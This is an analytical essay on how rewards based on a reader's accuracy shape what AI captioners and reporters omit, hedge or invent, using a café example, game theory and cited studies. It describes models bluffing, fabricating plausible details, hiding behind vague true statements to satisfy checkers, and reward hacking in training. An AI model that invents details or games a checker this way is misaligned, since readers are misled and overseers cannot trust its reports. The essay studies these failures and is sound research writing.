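We can't use disclosure games to predict whether a reporter will invent things, because they assume that reporters never make false claims. Milgrom's salesman can be vague but can't lie, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws or because the buyer can watch a demonstration. A language model, however, can write "hygiene score 0.9" about any café. If readers can't check the claim, the game becomes cheap talk and the unravelling argument fails, because customers who assumed the worst of silent owners would push those owners into making up scores.

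### What a length limit leaves out

Grossman mentions a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would help a patient choose between two doctors. The doctor leaves it out, however impressive it is, because explaining it might take four years of medical training.

A reporter with limited space faces this problem for every fact. Under the reader-accuracy reward, a fact's value is the probability that a question is about it, multiplied by the accuracy the fact adds when one is. Suppose the reporter has room for two of the following facts, all of similar length.

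| Fact | Chance of a question about it | Reader's accuracy without it | Reader's accuracy with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve of the fourteen tables have customers | 50% | 25% | 100% | 0.375 |
| The umbrella is blue (the reporter is 60% sure) | 30% | 25% | 60% | 0.105 |
| The café has chairs | 40% | 95% | 100% | 0.02 |
| A notice in the window warns that the pastries contain nuts | 1% | 25% | 100% | 0.0075 |

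The reporter earns the most by including the tables and the umbrella. Although questions about the chairs are common, it leaves them out because nearly every reader assumes that a café has them. It also leaves out the nut warning, even though it read the warning correctly and a reader with an allergy would want it more than everything else in the report. A wrong answer about nuts reduces the reporter's pay no more than a wrong answer about an umbrella. To get the warning into the report, the designers would have to make it worth 14 times as much, either by asking about it more often or by giving the question more weight.

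These values also depend on what else is in the report. "The terrace is nearly full" would be useful by itself but adds almost nothing after "twelve of the fourteen tables have customers".

Some developers charge for length instead of capping it, and a fact then has to be worth more than its words cost. A twelve-word nut warning worth 0.0075 no longer pays once each word costs more than about 0.0006. (Captioners can also say less because developers penalize their errors, which is a separate cause.)

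Removing the limit wouldn't reliably restore the warning. Including it would now increase the reward, but too little for training to have much effect. Under the earlier formula for ideal training, with β at 20, a model that starts out mentioning such warnings in 5% of its reports would mention them in about 6% after training. A fact worth 0.375 that also started at 5% would end up in about 99%. The warning is missing partly because people asked about it too rarely for the model to learn to include it.

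A reporter who wants to impress fills the same space with favourable facts instead. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. This suggests that changing the questions could tell the two motives apart. If questions about allergies became common, a reporter trained on reader accuracy should start to mention the nut warning, while an owner trying to sell pastries would still leave it out.

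### Vague words without a conflict of interest

A reporter short of space can also compress each fact, for instance by writing "busy" instead of giving the number of tables in use. In the earlier game about the share of tables in use, a reporter with no bias and only two words does best to write "quiet" when the share is below one half and "busy" when it is above. The reader then answers 0.25 on reading "quiet" and 0.75 on reading "busy".

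In the Crawford and Sobel game, a reporter with a bias of 0.12 also ended up with two intervals, so a vague report doesn't by itself show that interests conflict. Allowing a third word would lower the average squared error from about 0.021 to 0.009 if the reporter were unbiased, but the biased reporter couldn't use the extra word credibly.

The best vocabulary also depends on which cases are common. If nine cafés in ten have fewer than half their tables in use, and the shares are spread evenly within each half of the range, the best dividing line drops from one half to one third. "Quiet" then covers everything up to a third and "busy" covers the rest. The reader answers 1/6 for "quiet" and 1/2 for "busy", and the average squared error is 0.017, compared with 0.021 for a split at one half.

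Common cases thus get the finer description, and the same word covers a packed café and one that is 40% full. A reader who hears "busy" about the packed café will be wrong by half the range. Much as with the nut warning, most of the loss falls on the rare case. The reporter and reader may not even find the best vocabulary, because splitting the range in the middle is still an equilibrium here. If the reader answers 0.25 and 0.75, the reporter can't do better just by moving the line, nor can the reader just by changing the answers.

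### What readers infer from a gap

Unravelling depends on readers treating silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game with human participants. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, a receiver then acted, and both were asked what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

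Suppose employers treated a missing transcript from one of Smith's students as average and assumed a grade of 3.0. Every student below 3.0 would then withhold their transcript, and those students would average 2.5. Employers who never found this out would go on overestimating them by half a grade point, and the unravelling would stop there.

Company managers seem to depart from the theory in the other direction, issuing bad-news forecasts more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain (Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma 2020, cited in Smith). Managers may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. The basic models leave out both motives because they assume that managers care only about the current share price.

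More scepticism wouldn't necessarily help someone reading a report from a model trained on reader accuracy. Suppose one café window in ten carries a nut warning. If the reporter never mentions these warnings, the chance of a warning is still 10% when the report is silent. If it mentions half of them, silence lowers the chance to about 5%. Silence rules out a warning only if the reporter mentions every one. A reader who always assumed the worst, like Grossman's buyers, would wrongly conclude that the pastries probably contain nuts, and a trusting reader would wrongly conclude that they don't. To interpret the silence correctly, readers would need to know roughly what questions the reporter trained on and how much space it had, and most know neither.

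Language models that serve as readers in training also have to interpret what a report leaves out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines the related skill of using other players' past actions to infer hidden information, such as an opponent's card in a version of Kuhn poker or the secret word in a game called The Chameleon. It compares the beliefs that models state with those that probes recover from the models' internal activations. However, noticing an omission may be a different skill from interpreting a bet or a clue, which is something a player did.

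How a frozen reader responds to silence also changes how much the reporter loses by omitting something. Suppose the reader takes silence to mean that there is no warning. If the photograph does show one, silence leaves the reader with 0% accuracy on the warning instead of 25%, so mentioning it is worth 0.01 instead of 0.0075. The same happens if the reader answers "not given" whenever the report is silent. In both cases, mentioning the warning is still worth less than a tenth as much as mentioning the umbrella's colour.

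## Hedging: when stating doubt pays

A reporter that mentions the umbrella's colour can state it flatly or admit that it is unsure. The basic reader-accuracy reward counts only right answers, so it gives no credit for admitting doubt. Developers can change this by scoring the reader's confidence, or by penalizing wrong answers and letting the reader decline to answer. Either way, hedging increases the reporter's reward only if the reader responds to the hedge.

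### What a hedge earns under plain accuracy

As before, the model assigns a 60% probability to the café umbrella being blue and 40% to it being red. Blue and red are two of the four colours it can choose from.

| Report | How the reader answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| "The umbrella is blue." | Blue | 60% |
| "The umbrella is blue, perhaps red." | The likelier colour | 60% |
| "The umbrella is blue, perhaps red." | Blue 60% of the time and red 40% | 52% |
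| Nothing about the colour | A guess among four | 25% |

The 52% is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. A language model can behave this way if it samples its answer at random instead of giving the most likely one. The hedge therefore never does better than the flat statement here, and with some readers it does worse.

Hedges can persist even when they earn no extra credit. Suppose a model starts out hedging in half of its reports and stating the colour flatly in the other half. Under the earlier formula for ideal training, that split stays the same if the reader always picks the likelier colour. If the reader instead picks in proportion to the odds and β is 20, the share of hedged reports falls to about 17%.

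A hedge can improve a reader's accuracy when the answer options leave out the more likely colour. If the options are red, green, yellow and white, a reader told only "blue" has to guess, while a reader told "blue, perhaps red" picks red.

### Scores that make doubt worth stating

Suppose instead that the reader states a probability that the umbrella is blue, and the penalty is the square of that probability's distance from 1 if the umbrella is blue, or from 0 if it isn't. If a flat "blue" makes the reader 95% sure, the penalty is 0.05² in 60% of cases and 0.95² in the other 40%, or 0.3625 on average. A report that leaves the reader 60% sure lowers the average penalty to 0.24.

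Under the Brier score, the average penalty for any other probability is 0.24 plus the square of its distance from 60%. Silence leaves the reader at 25%, and a flat "blue" leaves the reader at 95%. Both are 35 percentage points from 60%, so the average penalty is 0.3625 either way, and a flat "blue" is worth no more than leaving the colour out.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalises overconfidence more heavily. The reader divides its probability among the four colours and earns the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the true one, so the score is never above zero. An honest 60–40 split between blue and red earns −0.67 on average, and an even spread over all four colours earns −1.39. A reader who puts 95% on blue and divides the rest equally earns −1.67 on average, so the flat statement now earns less than silence.

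The other remedy lets the reader decline. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses k and declining earns 0, a reader with confidence c expects to earn c − k(1 − c) by answering. Answering beats declining only when c is above k/(1 + k), which is 25% for k = 1/3 and 75% for k = 3. With k = 1/3, a blind guess among four options earns 0 on average, the same as declining.

With k at 3, a reader who believes a flat "blue" answers and loses 0.6 on average. A reader told that blue is 60% likely declines and loses nothing. With k at 1/3, both readers answer and earn about 0.47, so the hedge adds nothing. The audio captioner described earlier, whose reader can answer "not given", corresponds to a k of 0 when the key holds a real answer, so declining never pays there. (A test of MaxIM also included an option to abstain.)

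Both remedies affect the reporter's pay only through what the reader believes. Suppose the reader becomes 95% sure the colour is blue whether or not the report adds "perhaps red". Hedged and unhedged reports then earn the same, and with k at 3 both lose 0.6. The reporter does best to leave the colour out, so a penalty meant to encourage hedging would encourage omission instead.

A reader that learns can correct for a reporter whose confidence is consistently too high or too low. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that a reader with enough labelled data can recover the right probability from a biased one. A frozen reader can't learn this correction during training, so the reporter's reward for writing "probably" or "perhaps" depends on how the reader already interprets those words.

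### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking exams. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, students do better by guessing, however unsure they are. Their bluffs also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn".

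In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that when a test gives credit only for correct answers, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one answer has some chance of being right and "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

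They also trace some errors to an earlier stage of training, when models learn to predict text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but grading by accuracy discourages this.

Declining to answer has a large effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, because it declined most of the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks first on accuracy alone. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% correct to o4-mini's 20.2%.

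Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models generally declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

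Other models can be too cautious. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines how GPT-4o, an older model, behaves when told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold. According to a model fitted to its behaviour, GPT-4o would decline half the time at a threshold of about 46%, even when it was 80% confident. Training one model to follow any threshold has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses this problem after earlier attempts failed. The researchers involved blamed those failures on noise from training across the full range of thresholds.

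*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) qualifies the exam argument. It points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but don't separate the two empirically. Its experiment compares obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones, which keeps the model's ability roughly constant while changing what an honest answer would be.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that eliminating hallucinations unavoidably makes a model less useful. A model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But if it answers only when it is at least 75% sure, it will decline every question, including those it would have gotten right. The paper also argues that many claimed reductions in hallucination come from models refusing more often, without any improvement in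 their underlying ability.

A reporter is under less pressure than the student, who has to choose between an answer and "I don't know". The reporter can express doubt and still leave the reader free to guess. If the reader always picks the likelier colour, hedging doesn't reduce the reporter's pay.

### What training does to confidence

Training that rewards only correct final answers may make models less reliable elsewhere. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared twelve models on three hallucination benchmarks and found that those trained with large-scale reinforcement learning or on long chains of reasoning hallucinated much more than their counterparts. They argue that this is partly because a model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, and so gets no signal to change. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, though, because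 several of the models had learned from another model's written reasoning instead of through reinforcement learning.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two rewards. One gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other, called RLCR, also required the model to state its confidence and subtracted the squared error of that confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model still maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

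Under a logarithmic penalty, a model could score higher by giving an answer it knew to be wrong. Answering "blue" with an honest confidence of 60% would earn −0.07 on average, while answering "purple" with a confidence of 0% would earn 0. Damani and colleagues avoid this problem by using a score with a limited range.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the two trained models were about equally accurate, at 63.0% and 62.1%, but the one trained with RLCR was much better calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained with the plain reward. On six other datasets, the original model's error was 0.40. Training with the plain reward raised it to 0.46, and training with RLCR lowered it to 0.21.

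Forecasting gives similar results. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports on models trained with several proper scoring rules. On 965 held-out questions, every trained model had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the original model.

Even with a proper score, the training algorithm can distort the probabilities that a model learns to report. GRPO, a widely used version of the group-based training described earlier, normally divides the difference between each output's score and the group average by the group's standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training forecasting agents, explains how this division can cause the distortion.

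Suppose a group's reports all leave the reader close to 60% sure that the umbrella is blue. In the 60% of photographs where it is blue, the slightly more confident reports score above average. In the other 40%, the slightly less confident ones do. Under the Brier score, the push towards less confidence is 1.5 times as strong per photograph, so the two pushes cancel out overall. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes them equally strong per photograph. Because the push towards more confidence occurs more often, the reports then drift towards certainty.

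Training also can't reinforce hedges that the model never produces. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate reward for saying "I don't know". On multiple-choice questions, moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. On open-ended questions, the models explored too little. Teaching them to abstain before starting reinforcement learning partly solved this problem.

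If the reward for abstaining is too high, a model may hardly answer at all. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, with a reward of b for "I don't know" and r for a right answer. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering initially had the higher expected reward whenever 0.7 × r was greater than b. No run that met this condition collapsed (ended up answering at most a fifth of the test problems), but runs did collapse when the reward for abstaining was high enough compared with the expected reward for answering.

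When honesty and bluffing earn nearly equal rewards at the start of training, those initial rewards don't determine the outcome. In a logic task from the same study, a bluff always earned a reward, while an honest verdict earned one only if a checker accepted the model's justification. In one set of runs, honest verdicts initially earned 95% as much as bluffs. All four runs with the checker first drifted towards bluffing and then recovered, because the justifications improved with practice. Four runs with random rewards of the same initial average collapsed into bluffing. In collapsed runs, a probe could still detect the truth in the model's internal activations, so a model that stops reporting something may still represent it.

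### Rewarding the reader's forecasts

An early version of the reader-accuracy reward used a proper score. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts. They rewarded a model for the forecasts a reader made from its paragraphs, which the model wrote from memory rather than from a document or picture.

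Their method first teaches the model to hedge. The original model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model summarizes them in one paragraph, stating each claim with more or less confidence depending on how often it appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary gives those odds. The original model then learns to imitate the summaries.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a trained reader extracts the possible answers to a question from the paragraph and assigns a probability to each. The reward is the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, minus a penalty if the probabilities don't add up to 1 and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The logarithm is safe here because the reward depends on the probability assigned to the right answer, so a deliberately wrong answer gains nothing, even if the paragraph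 admits that it is wrong.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia to be linguistically calibrated and compared it with a version rewarded for giving correct answers. Readers of the calibrated model made much better calibrated forecasts, with equal or better accuracy. This held for both human and simulated readers, and for simulated readers it also held on science questions. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so the results apply best to people who rely heavily on the model.

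The model also wrote biographies, a task it hadn't trained on. In a paragraph about Rory Byrne, a South African racing-car designer, it gave 75% confidence that he worked as a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. The birthplace hedge conveys the model's doubt, but both options are wrong, and a reader would probably rule out South Africa. Many of the model's other hedges are percentages, which are easy to interpret. Band and colleagues leave open how closely people and models agree on vaguer phrases.

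Later methods treat parts of the problem separately. RLCR scores the model's stated confidence in its own answer, so it needs no separate reader. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a successor, DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because the two goals can conflict. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that corrects an estimate of the model's confidence, looks up hedging phrases that match the result and rewrites the answer with them.

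### Experts who want to look accurate

Paying an expert for appearing well informed is different from paying for what the reader learns. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), an expert cares only about an evaluator's opinion of them. The evaluator revises that opinion after comparing the expert's report with what turns out to be true.

Suppose nine in ten café umbrellas are blue, the rest are red, and an expert's glimpses are right 80% of the time. If the expert glimpses red, the chance that the umbrella is red is only 31%, because red umbrellas are rare. If the evaluator takes reports at face value and admires experts who turn out to be right, the expert does better by saying "blue". The expert then says "blue" after every glimpse, so the report carries no information. If the two colours were equally common, a glimpse of red would make red 80% likely, and the expert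 would report it.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that such experts typically don't want to reveal what they observed, and can credibly communicate only part of it. In their model in *Professional Advice* (1999), the strength of the expert's information can vary continuously. Even the most informative equilibrium then has at most two messages, which convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength, which is what a hedge is meant to convey.

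In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. As predicted, participants reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain. However, they often misreported even when truthful reporting could have been an equilibrium.

A reporter paid by plain accuracy has no such reason to hide the glimpse of red, but no reason to mention it either, because the reader answers "blue" either way. Under the Brier score, the reporter earns more by mentioning it, because this raises the reader's probability of red from 10% to 31%, which lowers the average penalty by about 0.04.

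### Useful doubt and empty vagueness

Cautious wording can also protect a reporter from error without telling the reader anything. The table compares four ways to describe the uncertain umbrella. It assumes that the reader interprets each one sensibly, except for taking the flat statement too seriously.

| Wording | Chance that the statement is true | Reader's probability of blue | Average squared error |
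|---|---|---|---|
| "The umbrella is blue." | 60% | 95% | 0.3625 |
| "It is 60% likely to be blue, otherwise red." | One photograph can't settle the odds | 60% | 0.24 |
| "It is blue or red." | 100% | 50% | 0.25 |
| "It is a coloured umbrella." | 100% | 25% | 0.3625 |

A checker that rewards true sentences gives full marks to both "blue or red" and "coloured". The reader's score differs between them because "blue or red" rules out two of the four options and "coloured" rules out none.

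This kind of evasion occurs in practice. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained against hallucination learned to avoid errors by giving less information, and proposes countermeasures. ClaimDiff-RL, a method for training models to describe images, penalizes ambiguous phrases. Less precise claims can also raise a model's measured accuracy. Even before its reinforcement learning, Band and colleagues' model was more accurate in the biographies than the one rewarded for correctness. They attribute this to a higher share of less precise but correct claims.

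Putting the same hedge on everything is harder to detect. Suppose the reporter is 60% sure of blue for half of the umbrellas it describes and 99% sure for the other half, but writes "probably blue" for all of them. A reader who learns what the phrase means on average will be 79.5% sure each time. The reader is then perfectly calibrated, since 79.5% of the umbrellas are blue, so calibration error alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Plain accuracy wouldn't either, because "blue" is the best answer for every umbrella.

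The loss adds about 0.04 to the average Brier penalty. When a wrong answer loses 3 points, the reader answers every time, because its 79.5% is above the 75% threshold. It loses an average of 0.6 points on each doubtful umbrella, and it would have declined to answer on all of these if the reporter had reserved "probably" for them.

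## Plausible fabrication: when an invented detail pays or costs nothing

The umbrella was at least partly visible, but the menu board is a blur to the reporter. Whoever wrote the questions could read the board. An honest reporter can only call it unreadable or leave it out. But a language model has learned what cafés usually serve, so it can make up a likely drink, which will sometimes match the answer key.

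### What a guess is worth

Suppose the question about the board is which drink comes first on it, with four options that always include espresso. Let q be the chance that a question concerns this detail, s the chance that the reporter's guess is right, and r the chance that the reader would answer correctly without help. If no question concerns the board, the guess changes nothing. If one does, a reader who trusts the report repeats the guess and is right with probability s instead of r. The average gain from stating the guess as an observation is therefore

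q × (s − r).

Suppose one question in ten is about the menu board, espresso is listed first in 45% of cafés that look like this one, and a reader without that detail guesses at random among the four options. Writing "the menu board lists espresso first" then adds 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.02 to the expected reward. Under the earlier formula for ideal training, a model that initially invents this detail in 10% of such reports would invent it in about 14% of them after training with β = 20, and in about 86% with β = 200.

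The exam student described by Kalai and colleagues has a stronger reason to guess, because the student gains from any chance of being right. The reporter gains only as far as the report improves on what the reader would have managed alone. If the reader knows as much about cafés as the reporter does, it picks espresso anyway, so r is also 0.45 and the reporter neither gains nor loses by inventing the detail.

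The reader may even have more information than the reporter, because it sees the question and the answer options. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025 on popular tests of visual understanding with the images removed. On MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly, or 48%, compared with 76% when it had the images and 25% for blind guessing among four options. A reader in training is in much the same position when the report omits the detail a question asks about. With r at 0.48, the invented espresso would lower the expected reward by 0.003. Some of the 48% probably comes from test questions that leaked into the model's training data, so r should be lower on new questions. But r can rise as the reader trains. In *Mirage*, a small text-only model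 fine-tuned on chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays, outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Designers can respond by deleting questions that models answer correctly without the source. Asadi and colleagues propose this for tests, and it removed about three quarters of the questions in the three tests they tried it on. It could backfire as a filter for training questions. Suppose espresso comes first on 45% of boards, tea on 25%, and wine and lemonade on 15% each. A reader with no report always picks espresso, so the filter deletes every café where espresso is the answer. Tea is then right for 25 of the remaining 55 cafés, or 45%, and the unaided reader is never right. With q still at 0.1, a reporter that learned to write "tea" would gain 0.045, more than twice the earlier gain from writing "espresso".

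A reporter can also guess better than its reader because it sees the rest of the picture. Small white cups on the tables make espresso likelier. The reporter could mention the cups and get the same reward, provided the reader infers the espresso. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) found that language models often state the inference instead. In one conversation, two people discuss who can pick Johnny up from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls him "their son". About 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B were of this kind, compared with 1% for BART, an older summarizer. These were general-purpose models that had not been rewarded for a reader's accuracy, so a reporter may already have this habit when its training begins.

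### "Espresso" and "probably espresso"

Suppose the model instead reports that the board is unreadable but probably lists espresso first. As with the umbrella, the hedged guess earns as much as the flat claim if the reader acts on it, so the gain is again 0.02. The payment rewards the guess whether or not the report presents it as something the model saw.

The wording that was more common in the starting model then stays more common. Under the formula for ideal training, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also derives, two reports with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other. If a model begins with nine flat claims about espresso for every hedged one, and both kinds earn the same reward, training scales their probabilities by the same factor and the ratio stays at nine to one.

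Those starting odds probably favour the unhedged claim. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of models' wrong answers. Hedges were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But when a prompt left out what it was referring to, only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or pointed out the gap. Asadi and colleagues found similar behaviour when they put 200 questions about missing images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in this kind of testing raised the figure to 90–100% for most of them.

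One of their results complicates the claim that a reporter earns the same whether it pretends or admits that it is guessing. GPT-5.1 scored higher on three tests when it answered as though the image were there than when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. If a reporter's guesses are also better when it writes as though it could read the board, then s is higher for the flat claim, and the reporter earns more by pretending. With s at 0.45 for the flat claim and 0.40 for the admitted guess, the gains would be 0.020 and 0.015. However, GPT-5.1 could see the question and the options, and Asadi and colleagues think it exploited hidden patterns in the tests. A reporter writes before it sees any question, so this advantage may not carry over.

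### Details that no question touches

The reporter's informed guess about the espresso raises the reward because a question may be about the espresso and the guess is better than the reader's own. Now suppose the reporter also invents a chalk drawing of a cat next to the menu, and no question is about cats or drawings. Then q is zero for the drawing, so the gain is zero however good the guess is.

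Under the ideal formula, a model that adds the cat to 30% of its reports before training still adds it to 30% afterward, provided that reports with and without the cat are otherwise alike. Only the KL penalty keeps the rate there. Without it, every rate gets the same reward, so the model can drift to any of them. Even with the penalty, practical algorithms only approximate the 30% result, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes.

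Reports that contain inventions often differ in other ways from reports that don't. Suppose half of a model's reports are full descriptions that earn 0.8 and half are brief descriptions that earn 0.6. An untested invention appears in 40% of the full reports and 10% of the brief ones, or 25% overall. With β at 20, training makes about 98% of the reports full, and the invention then appears in about 39% of all reports. The invention earns nothing itself, but it becomes more common because it tends to appear in the style that earns more. Shapira and colleagues' theorem describes this kind of correlation.

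There is some evidence that inventions cluster where a description is most informative. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) reports that in long machine-written captions, unsupported specifics peak in the middle, where the caption is becoming more detailed. Towards the end, the models often avoid concrete claims altogether. Long human captions showed almost no such peak, but that comparison is weak because the checker's reference came from the same human text. Tang and colleagues found that CapRL's trained captioner scored 0.86 points lower on correctness than its starting model. Either informed guesses or untested details could explain the drop.

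The starting model's habits also determine what it invents, which isn't always the most likely detail. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model named diseases far more often overall, with heart attacks and melanoma among the most frequent. Guesses like these would soon lose reward if they were tested, because most people don't have melanoma, but training doesn't correct untested details.

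### The argument from spare room

In Lemma 1 of the MaxIM paper, Jeong and colleagues make a formal argument about invention, which they call the hallucination failure mode. In their setting, a model writes a summary of a history, and the target is whatever a reader will later need to know, such as the answers to some questions. They examine the objective of making the target as predictable as possible from the summary, which is close to a reader-accuracy reward with a logarithmic score and an ideal reader. According to the lemma, this objective alone leaves the summary under-specified, so a model can satisfy it with plausible text that has no basis in the history.

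Their justification has five steps.

1. A useful summary must contain some real information. The model writes it from the history alone, so the summary has to share at least as much information with the history as it does with the answers. (This is the data processing inequality: processing data can't create information about something else.)
2. The answers need little room. Ten questions with four options each carry at most 20 bits, while 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry about 8,300.
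3. Many different summaries therefore support exactly the same answers.
4. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its pretrained habits, so it fills the remaining room with fluent, likely text that doesn't have to come from the history.
5. Suppose the summary consists of a part drawn from the history and some filler that depends only on that part. The filler tells an ideal reader nothing more about the answers and hides nothing, so the objective is "completely unchanged".

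In the café example, "twelve of the fourteen tables have customers" would come from the source. The filler could be "the board lists cappuccino", which the model tends to add whenever it describes a busy café.

The fifth step establishes an equality, so the argument shows that the objective permits ungrounded text, and doesn't show that it prefers it. Filler that accurately described the paving stones would score the same, and so would stopping early. Only the fourth step favours invention, and it is a claim about the pretrained model. A model that began by filling spare room with accurate details would go on doing so. The lemma also states that the model maximizes the randomness in its summary that the history doesn't explain, but nothing in the objective pushes that randomness up. (Jeong and colleagues' own experiments gave mixed results on whether summaries contradict their sources more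 often without an added reward for grounding.)

The lemma understates the problem in another respect. An ideal reader already knows how often cafés serve espresso, so r is never below s for a detail the reporter made up from general knowledge. The argument therefore covers inventions that earn nothing but omits informed guesses, which pay only because real readers know less than the reporter or use their knowledge less well.

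Randomness is also an imperfect measure of fabrication. If a model adds the invented sentence "the board lists cappuccino" to every description of a busy café, it adds no randomness. Wording the same true fact in five different ways does add some.

### What holds invention back

The formula q × (s − r) assumes that the guess affects only one answer, but a false detail can also cause wrong answers to related questions. If the board lists only wine, a reader who believes it lists espresso may also wrongly answer that the place is a coffee shop. *CaptionQA* (2025), which tests captions through a reader's answers, treats this kind of wrong answer as evidence that the caption is missing something or misleading. Suppose one question in ten is related, and a false claim about espresso lowers the reader's accuracy on it by 40 percentage points. The claim is false 55% of the time, so the expected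 loss is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.022, slightly more than the 0.02 that the guess gains. A right guess might also help with related questions, which would reduce this loss. No question relates to the chalk cat, so a false claim about it causes no such loss.

Any charge for length makes the invented cat a pure loss, but the invented espresso is much harder to deter. Its six-word sentence is worth 0.02, so including it pays until the charge exceeds about 0.0033 per word. The twelve-word nut warning stops paying at about 0.0006 per word. A charge between those two figures would remove a true allergy warning and keep an invented drink. A cap on length would also favor the espresso over the warning, since the espresso is worth as much as the remark that the café has chairs and more than twice as much as the warning.

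A penalty for wrong answers or unsupported sentences can turn the gain into a loss.

### Inventions that turn out to be true

In 45% of these cafés, espresso is first on the board, so the invented detail is true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, argued that true additions aren't always a fault. Given a news article that mentioned only "Mr Juncker", BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which would help a reader who didn't know the name. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in BART's summaries. Of these, 15.5% were true but couldn't be inferred from the article, and 14.8% were additions that were false or that they couldn't verify, so about half of what the model added was true.

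Later work on newer models has tried to define such claims more exactly. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled an unsupported claim "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning backed it and a reader would accept or welcome it. Annotators often disagreed on the borderline labels. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a logical test instead of asking what a reader would accept. They call a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document alone doesn't imply it but the document and outside knowledge together do. For example, one article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary counts this as a win at the Masters Tournament. That follows only with the outside knowledge that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. On average, about 9% of the models' sentences were Out-Dependent. About another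 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations.

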